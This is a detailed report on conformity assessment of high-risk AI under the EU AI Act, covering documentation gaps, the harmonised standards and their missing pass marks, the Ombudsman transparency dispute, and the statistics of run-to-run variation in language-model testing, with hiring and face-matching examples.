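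An assessor who also has the logs and data can recalculate the provider's figures and look for the gaps and overlaps described above. Logs from real use show which inputs the system receives. If half of the station's footage comes from dark platforms and the test set contains only bright images, the declared accuracy may be too high.

Access to the parameters, also called weights, lets the assessor run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. The assessor can then calculate which small changes to an image would alter the result most, which finds weaknesses much faster than trial and error. It can also examine which parts of a face influence a match. But a large model has so many parameters that reading them does not explain its decisions the way reading a rulebook would.

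*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence a hiring company could collect with open and closed language models. An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download. With a closed model, the company can change details in an applicant's CV and compare the scores, remove parts of a CV to see what affects the result, and log what the system does. With an open model, it can also look inside the model to analyse which features drive a score, and test for faults after the model changes.

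The paper also lists benchmark results as evidence from open models, although a company can usually run a benchmark on a closed model through its online interface. It acknowledges that open models remain hard to interpret. Open models therefore have a limited advantage, which matters more for explaining a score than for measuring one.

The hiring company rents a closed model and does not have its parameters. It therefore has less access to the model its product depends on than Annex VII could give a notified body to the face-matching model. Even if the Commission extended Annex VII to hiring software, a notified body would need the supplier's cooperation to obtain the parameters.

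### What the files lack

The same dependence on the supplier leaves gaps in the hiring company's file. Punzi and colleagues, who include staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. One question asks which features of an applicant the provider assumes will predict job performance. Another asks how the system calculates its score and whether the provider can see the whole calculation, including any parts done by another company's model. A provider that rents a closed model has to answer that it cannot see those parts.

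The Act contributes to the problem. The supplier of a general-purpose model must prepare detailed documentation under Annex XI, but only the AI Office and national authorities can demand it. Companies that build on the model receive the shorter list in Annex XII. Punzi and colleagues call this list a strict subset of Annex XI, which is nearly right, since Annex XII adds only a few practical details, such as the maximum input length.

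Annex XII does not require the supplier to disclose the model's main design choices, the reasons for them, what it trained the model to optimise, or how it looked for bias in the training data. Annex IV requires the hiring company to explain its own design choices and what its tool optimises, but the company has no automatic right to the same information about the model that produces the scores.

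According to the paper, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not solve this because it is voluntary and largely follows the same two lists. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between supplier and provider could fill the gap, but a small company has little power to negotiate, and the supplier can invoke trade secrets. These findings come from an analysis of the legal texts and work with the bank's developers and compliance staff. Nobody used the checklist on a finished file, so the paper shows which information a provider may be unable to obtain, but not how often files lack it.

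*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes TERE4AI, software that uses a language model to collect facts about a system from its documentation. A fixed set of rules then determines the system's risk level, and the language model writes a list of requirements for that system. The researchers worked with documentation from real systems and, because high-risk products are often proprietary, searched for it in public code collections on GitHub.

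Ten of 128 projects met the researchers' criteria, which included having documentation and stating the facts that determine the risk level. Some criteria had nothing to do with documentation, so the other 118 projects were not all poorly documented. The researchers tested the software on two of the ten, a tool that ranks CVs and a program that marks organs and other structures in medical scans.

TERE4AI looks for 44 facts, such as the system's field of use, its degree of autonomy and signs of a banned practice. It found no value for 38 of them in the CV tool's documentation and for 39 in the medical program's. These figures do not measure how much of Annex IV is missing, because the 44 facts serve to classify a system. Few developers would think to record that their software does not carry out social scoring, and neither project had to produce a file under the Act. Still, the researchers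 had picked projects whose documentation included the deciding facts, so the documentation of many other projects probably contains even less.

Missing facts can make even a system's classification uncertain. Five AI ethics experts all considered the CV tool high-risk. For the medical program, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. The software had classified the medical program under a rule for biometric categorisation, and two of the experts commented that the documentation alone did not support using that rule.

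The experts also rated a sample of 37 requirements that the software had written. The majority found all of them correct and complete when compared with the passages of the Act cited in the requirements. A second language model gave the same verdict on all 37, but a program that always answered "good" would have done equally well, because the experts had found almost no faults. The experiment therefore does not show that a language model could find the weak points in a provider's file.

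Some experts objected that vague requirements don't make clear how much a developer has to do or how anyone would verify it. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV tool named program files that no expert had opened, and TERE4AI does not read code either. A sixth expert, who rated only part of the sample, found the requirements hard to assess in isolation and suggested that specialists in governance, law and engineering review them together.

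## Do the technical standards say how good a system must be?

The AI Act sets no numerical pass marks, and so far the harmonised standards don't either. They don't limit how many passengers the face-matching software may misidentify, or how far the hiring tool's scores may differ between men's and women's CVs that are otherwise identical. The only standard with legal effect covers how a company manages its work. The most advanced drafts describe how to manage risks or measure results, but let the provider set the pass mark.

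### How a standard gains legal effect

The process starts with a request from the Commission. It made its request for AI standards in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final text. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021 and whose experts come from the national standards bodies. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains the fixed vocabulary these experts use. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so a provider can skip a test that it "should" run and still follow the standard. In the AI standards, Annex ZA lists which clauses cover which provisions of the Act, and the presumption of conformity is limited to that list.

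A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission must check the text against the Act and its own standardisation request before citing it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

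The Commission can hire outside consultants for this check, but it uses its own staff for AI standards. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in a reply on 12 February 2026 that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and able to demonstrate compliance objectively. About a dozen officials applied these criteria to all the AI drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

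In October 2025, with the standards already late, CEN and CENELEC made two main changes to the procedure, set out in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could be published without the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. The two organisations called these measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

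The shortcut saves time but weakens the enquiry. If a laboratory commented that a draft test method set no minimum number of test cases, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard anyway, and providers could rely on it for years before a new version corrected the fault. The Commission's power to refuse citation is the main remaining safeguard. The first AI standard did not use the shortcut. Its catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

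### What EN 18286 covers

That first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026.

EN 18286 has a modest legal effect, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything". Its Annex ZA covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. It does not cover the rest of Article 11, on what the documentation must contain and demonstrate. The version that went to enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*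 (2025), also listed Article 72, on monitoring after sale, as covered, but the final annex does not.

If the hiring company follows EN 18286, an authority must presume that the company has suitable procedures for designing, testing and changing its tool, managing data and reporting serious incidents, and that its technical file exists and is current. The authority need not presume that the file is convincing, that the test data represent real applicants or that the tool ranks them fairly. The company could run its paired-CV test before every release, as its procedure requires, and record a gap of five points each time, but the company itself chose the limit that determines whether five points is too many.

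The standard's enquiry draft defines "quality" as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. The regulatory requirement for accuracy is an "appropriate" level, so the definition does not establish how accurate a system must be. For methods of testing accuracy, the draft referred to another standard that JTC 21 had not finished.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which reports the views of the consumer organisation ANEC, describes EN 18286 as addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Annex ZA gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements on any of these subjects, although the description could be read to mean that a company following the standard has met them.

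*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a slide deck for the certification company BSI, states that EN 18286 is neither a product conformity assessment procedure nor a risk management system. Another slide, which advertises BSI's testing service, wrongly claims that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. The hiring company assesses itself, and deployers need no conformity assessment merely for using a system.

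### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

A company's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited the standard. The Commission considered whether the standard could serve for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences between the management system in the standard and the one in Article 17, both in their purpose and in what "risk" means.

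In ISO's management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. For the hiring company, that might be losing a large customer after bad publicity. The AI Act addresses harm to people, such as a qualified applicant who never gets an interview. If the tool wrongly rejects applicants and nobody notices, the applicants are harmed but the company may lose nothing.

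The work a company does to get the certificate is still useful. Naderi and colleagues found that the two standards overlap heavily on documentation, planning, staff competence and management responsibility. ISO/IEC 42001 contributes little on how each product behaves. They found no counterpart in it to the Act's duties on serious incident reporting, communication with authorities or a strategy for regulatory compliance. A company can also choose which of the standard's controls to apply.

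A certificate for EN 18286 would come closer to establishing the presumption of conformity, but the presumption depends on following the cited standard. The hiring company can claim it without a certificate, using its own records as evidence.

### The drafts in December 2026

The standards that deal with the system itself are still drafts. The table relies mainly on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. In early December 2026, none of these drafts appeared to have become a published standard, and EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited.

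| Draft | Subject | Latest dated status | Test method or pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | At public enquiry, May 2026 | Neither; the provider sets the acceptable risk and plans the tests |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft on sale, July 2026 | Neither |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development, July 2026 | Neither, judging by its title |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Neither, judging by its title |
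| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development, undated listing | Test methods expected; no pass mark in its scope |
| Formerly part of prEN 18229-2 | Robustness | In development, 2025 listing | High-level requirements; no pass mark in its scope |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Enquiry ended 26 May 2026 | Test method |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 | Neither, judging by its title |
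| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development, July 2026 | Possibly a test method |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | In development, July 2026 | Neither, judging by its title |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development, July 2026 | Neither; procedures for Annexes VI and VII |

The entries for cybersecurity, bias and data are the least certain. The title of the bias draft includes "concepts, measures and requirements", and "measures" could mean ways of measuring bias or steps to reduce it.

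Older documents number the parts of the 18229 series differently. Part 1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Accuracy is now in Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A company that looks up "prEN 18229-2" because the enquiry draft of the quality management standard cites it would find a document on transparency instead of the one it needs on accuracy.

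CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closest to addressing how good a system must be. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. The provider adopts a policy for setting the criteria, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, tests the system under a written plan, reduces the risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

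The face-matching company could follow all these steps with a limit of one false alert per 10,000 passers-by, and a competitor could follow them with a limit of one per 1,000. The draft restricts this freedom somewhat by requiring providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning accepted good practice, when they judge whether a system is suitable for sale. If most comparable products achieve one in 10,000, the competitor will struggle to defend its limit. But this comparison requires published error rates measured in similar conditions. The draft also has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

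This approach is hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand that standards leave no room for arbitrary choices. Documented reasons and evidence make a provider's choice of limits less arbitrary and give a notified body something to challenge, but they do not ensure that two providers set similar limits.

The computer vision draft, by contrast, deals directly with testing. According to CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it defines evaluation methods, explains how to choose and interpret them, and includes requirements on calculating the metrics and on the technical resources for the evaluation. With it, the face-matching company and a notified body could measure the miss rate in the same way, but they would still have to decide which rate was acceptable.

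Two international standards projects relate to the hiring tool. One covers the evaluation of language-processing systems, and the other covers performance measurement for tasks that include recommendation, which resembles ranking. Neither project has employment in its title.

Standards that contain test methods may not give a presumption of conformity on their own. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 divides the planned standards into primary ones, which were expected to have an Annex ZA, and supporting ones. The primary group covers risk management, data, cybersecurity and the 18229 series. The supporting group includes the drafts on computer vision and bias. Even a company that follows the computer vision standard exactly might therefore gain the presumption only if a cited primary standard requires that method.

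EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect around May 2027, only about seven months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. That could happen sooner if the formal vote is skipped, or later if the enquiry draws criticism.

### Who could set a pass mark?

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot set meaningful performance thresholds. An AI system is usually one part of a larger arrangement of equipment, staff and procedures, and the harm from an error depends on that arrangement. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so any single number for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

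They propose two layers. General standards would define families of tests and the evidence to collect, and would mark where a second document, called a sector profile, sets numerical limits. A profile for clinical decision support could take a general robustness test and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system detects) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A rail profile could use the same test with different limits. Laboratories could then reuse their tools and skills across sectors.

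The first half of the argument is convincing, except that general standards could set limits on the quality of the evidence even if they cannot set limits on performance. For example, they could require every provider to show with 95% confidence that its system meets its own threshold. The face-matching company, whose limit is one false alert per 10,000 people, would then need the test of about 30,000 people described earlier, rather than a test of 3,000. The same rule would suit a medical scanner. Bisconti and Galisai make a more limited suggestion, that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics.

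Setting minimum performance levels in a profile works better for medicine than for hiring. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had the disease, so a profile can set a minimum detection rate. An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A profile for employment would also have to cover jobs as different as warehouse work and surgery, and what counts as a good ranking of applicants differs between them.

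A limit on bias is also hard to set. The paired CVs should receive the same score for any job, but the harm from a given gap depends on how the employer uses the tool and who applies, and the provider controls neither. Suppose the tool scores applicants out of 100 and takes two points off women's CVs, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Every woman who deserves a score of 70 or 71 then loses her interview, which could be 50 women in one pool of applicants and five in another.

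An employment profile could still help by specifying the form of the paired-CV test, setting a maximum gap and requiring the instructions to warn employers about rigid cut-offs. Setting that maximum would mean deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate, and technical expertise alone cannot justify that choice. The July list of JTC 21's main projects includes no profile for hiring. The closest entry to a sector document is a planned technical report on risk management in critical digital infrastructure.

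Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring, when nobody knows the right threshold. This would suit a face-matching system, because its operators see false alerts. It suits the hiring tool less well, because the records usually don't show which applicants were wrongly rejected.

### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 also lets the Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications. It may do so if no standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable time and, among other grounds, the standards organisations have missed their deadline or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. A system that follows common specifications gains the same presumption as one that follows a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, so departing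 from them is harder than departing from a standard.

One advantage of a common specification is that the Commission could write a pass mark into it, after a vote by representatives of the member states. The Commission says it may not interfere in the technical content of standards, provided they meet the legal requirements. It can therefore reject a standard that lacks a suitable pass mark but cannot add one. Choosing a pass mark for hiring would be just as difficult in a common specification, but public authorities would be responsible for the choice.

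In February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance could help the hiring company decide what to test, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over transparency

If standards end up setting how much error or bias is acceptable, the people affected have an interest in knowing who wrote them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public.

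The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) that the 2024 judgment left open whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

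The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts and minutes. It argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. It also said it did not hold the experts' affiliations, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, arguing that these would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge.

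The Commission responded to the charge that industry dominates JTC 21 by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The survey is relevant, but the Commission said the results were on the standards organisations' platform, which requires a login. A headcount also does not show who writes the drafts or has time to attend the meetings. The Commission acknowledged that the cost and length of the process make it hard for civil society groups to take part.

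In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that their rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards. Even at the public stage, a draft can cost money to read, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) offers the logging draft from €90.50.

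The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman accepted that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. But Anjinho also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the organisations for more openness. That request was the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later.

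The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the first AI standards by the end of 2026, so any new openness may come too late to show how the experts settled the first versions.

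## Why do repeated runs of the same test differ?

The same team can test the same AI system twice and get different results, so even a standard with an exact pass mark would not settle every dispute about a test. The hiring tool might give an applicant 71 points in one run and 68 in the next, with the same CV, instructions and software. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, chance decides whether that applicant gets an interview, and an assessor who sees only one of the runs cannot tell.

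### Sampling, rounding and server load

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks unlikely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. The random numbers depend on a starting value called the seed, so a tester who changes only the seed can see how much the draws affect a score.

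In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models on mathematics tests with 20 random seeds each. They report standard deviations (the typical distance of a result from the average) of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The figures in their final results table, based on ten seeds, are smaller, at most 8.9 points on AIME'24, a 30-question competition paper. On a set of 500 problems, most models varied by less than two points. Short tests are volatile because each question counts for more, with one question in 30 worth 3.3 points. For these tests, they recommend at least ten seeds.

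Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Many AI models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a computer using this format adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the result is 1, because each sum is rounded back down.

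Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences mainly to batching. A server handles several users' requests together to save time, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch. The scores in the hiring company's test can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. Engineers have often blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run most AI models, whose many cores may finish in an unpredictable order. The paper argues against this explanation. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got an identical result each time.

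To measure the effect, the company sent one prompt, a request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, to a large language model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for later ones, so the responses diverged further.

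The company then replaced the operations responsible with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical, but the fix was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The serving software SGLang has since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

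Results also vary with hardware and number format. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups on AIME'24. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding, its accuracy did not vary. On the set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 points in FP32.

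FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few commercial services would use it throughout. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is almost as stable.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same reasoning model on AIME'24 with random sampling and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points across seeds. The two experiments used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but changing the hardware at temperature zero seems to have affected the score about as much as random sampling did.

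A model's outputs can change with the number format, even when both formats use 16 bits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of small models in BF16 and FP16, on the same hardware and at temperature zero. Runs within each format were identical, but 49% to 100% of the outputs differed between formats, depending on the model and the test.

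A test report that gives only the temperature therefore leaves out much of what determines the output. The hiring company rents its model over the internet and usually cannot see or control the supplier's batch sizes, hardware or number format.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

The face-matching software compares two photographs in a single calculation, with no random draw, and reports a match if their similarity score exceeds a threshold. Rounding may change a distant decimal place of the score, but this changes the decision only if the score was almost exactly at the threshold. The software also generates no later tokens that the error could affect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that such classifiers typically make their best prediction directly.

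The company should therefore get almost exactly the same error rate whenever it tests the same software on the same recorded footage. A noticeable difference would suggest that someone had changed the software, its settings or the footage. The error rate in live tests with volunteers would vary more, because people never walk past a camera in exactly the same way twice.

The hiring tool relies on a language model, so its runs can diverge at many more points. The number of these points grows if the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, compared with 1.71 for a model of similar size that did not reason at length.

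Variation can grow further in an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a search function over a series of steps, using each result to choose the next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six agents, each combining a model with a program that gives it tools, on 500 software repair tasks. They ran the test ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in all. An agent's highest and lowest scores at the same temperature differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread.

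A small difference between runs can grow into a different result. In one of the tasks, two attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but then one continued with "Let me search for" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Results can also vary widely between runs on office work. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

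*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) allows a direct comparison between an agent and a conventional classifier. The researchers gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. Six pairings of agent and model each did the task 52 times. The researchers then measured how well each resulting program distinguished late flights from on-time ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

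Results for a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the averages of the six pairings. But when the researchers retrained a finished program's classifier from scratch, the score changed by no more than about 0.0002. Nearly all the variation came from the agents that produced the classifiers and the hosted models behind those agents.

If the hiring company turned its tool into an agent that looks up employers and checks qualifications online, the scores would probably vary more, and the company would need to measure the variation again.

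### How uncertain is a pass rate?

Besides the variation between runs, a test score is uncertain because of the choice of test cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard statistics to both. If a system passes a share p of n cases, the standard error, or typical distance of that share from the true rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the hiring tool correctly recognises whether an applicant holds a required licence in 900 of 1,000 CVs. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 90%, plus or minus about 1.9 points.

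The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the tool will process in use. If the company made its 1,000 CVs by writing ten versions of each of 100 originals, it has fewer than 1,000 independent cases. Miller found that the standard error of one reading test tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, once the calculation accounted for several questions being about the same text.

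When the company runs every case K times and averages the results, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) has two parts:

variance = B/n + W/(nK)

B, the between-case variance, is large if the tool handles some CVs much better than others. W, the within-case variance, is large if the tool often gives different results for the same CV. Extra runs increase K and shrink only the W term, while extra cases shrink both terms.

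The table uses an example from Miller in which the system's chance of success rises evenly from 0% on the hardest case to 100% on the easiest. B is then 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Cases | Runs per case | Outputs needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.58 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.29 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.12 points |
| 1,000 | No limit | No limit | 0.91 points |
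| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.12 points |

Here, running 2,000 cases once gives the same precision as running 1,000 cases four times, with half as many outputs. But new cases may take more work than repeated runs, because someone has to find the CVs and establish the right answers.

In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. By the formula, a single run has a standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between seeds leaves a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs would therefore reduce the standard error only to about 6.9 points, and a thousand runs could not bring it below 6.7.

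Whether those 6.7 points matter depends on what the assessor wants to know. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. For the fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and averaging enough runs can make it negligible. But an assessor of the hiring tool wants to know how it will perform on future applicants, whose CVs are not in the test set, so the report must include the uncertainty from the choice of test cases.

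Two tests with the same average score can need different treatment. In NIST's analysis, a group of language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. Repeated runs of the same question gave more consistent results for the table problems, but results differed more from one table problem to another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic puzzles, and extra questions would help more with the table problems.

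Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the variation unless the system will also be used at that temperature. Lowering it may turn a case that the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, and a case that it gets right 40% of the time into one it always gets wrong. In the example above, this removes the within-case variance but triples the between-case variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is exactly as uncertain as one from a single run at the normal temperature. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. For one of the agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, setting it to zero cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

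Extra runs cannot average out a condition that stays the same in all of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated a test on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, even though each result was an average over several seeds. Hardware probably explains only part of this, because with ten seeds per cluster and a standard deviation of about 6 points between seeds, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

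Yuan and colleagues tested four models on AIME'24 in six set-ups that differed in batch size and number of GPUs. When they averaged 64 randomly sampled runs per set-up in BF16, each model's averages had a standard deviation of less than 0.9 points across the set-ups. The differences in set-up mostly seem to have added random variation, without consistently raising or lowering the score. An assessor can therefore reduce their influence by spreading the runs over different conditions.

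### Reproducibility as stability

If the same system gives different outputs, an assessor cannot require a repeated test to match the first one word for word. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". A laboratory would first fix the seeds and software versions and take a baseline measurement, then make deliberate changes that reflect normal use and record how much the measured property changes. The provider would declare which parts of the system are not deterministic, so the laboratory knows what variation to expect. Laboratories would report the variation they observe across runs and hardware.

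When Du and colleagues switched one small model between number formats, only 26% of its answers on a programming test stayed identical, but 97.6% kept the same pass or fail result. A rule requiring identical text would have rejected about three quarters of the answers, even though the result was unchanged for nearly all of them.

On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the same model's final answers changed between right and wrong. A model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread reported for a well-known benchmark does not apply universally, and that testers need to estimate their own.

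Bisconti and Galisai leave the acceptable amount of variation to sector profiles, and no such profile exists for hiring. More generally, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". For now, the hiring company has to choose its own tolerance, the largest difference between two runs that it will accept as normal.

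### A tolerance for the hiring tool

The assessor should set the tolerance for differences between runs before the formal test. Otherwise the assessor, who under internal control may be an employee of the company, could be tempted to dismiss any inconvenient difference as noise.

The assessor first chooses which property has to be stable. In the paired-CV test, this could be the average gap between the scores of men's and women's CVs over 200 pairs. The wording of the tool's comments can vary freely. The assessor then records the model version, the temperature, the company's instructions and the exact CVs, and lists what the company cannot control, such as the supplier's hardware and batch sizes.

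A pilot shows how much the result normally varies. The assessor runs the test ten times over a week, at busy and quiet hours, so that the load on the supplier's servers changes as it would in use. Suppose the average gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.42 points. Multiplying this by 2.26 gives a tolerance of about one point. The multiplier is higher than the usual 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Two runs of an unchanged tool should agree to within one point about 19 times out of 20.

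The tolerance is separate from the pass mark, which the company might set at an average gap of two points. If two formal runs give gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 points, they agree and the tool passes. Gaps of 2.9 and 3.1 agree more closely, but the tool fails. Gaps of 0.2 and 1.8 are both below the pass mark but differ by more than the tolerance. The assessor should then look for the cause before relying on either result.

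Annex IV does not require the company to report the number of runs or the spread of their results. Without this information, an authority that repeated the test and found a different gap could not tell whether the tool had changed.

### What a wide tolerance can hide

The weakness of this method is that it accepts larger differences when the tool is noisier. If the pilot had shown a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the tolerance would have been almost five points. Suppose the supplier then moved to a faulty configuration that took an extra three points off women's CVs. The fault would be larger than the pass mark, but the difference from the previous run could still fall within the tolerance and look like noise.

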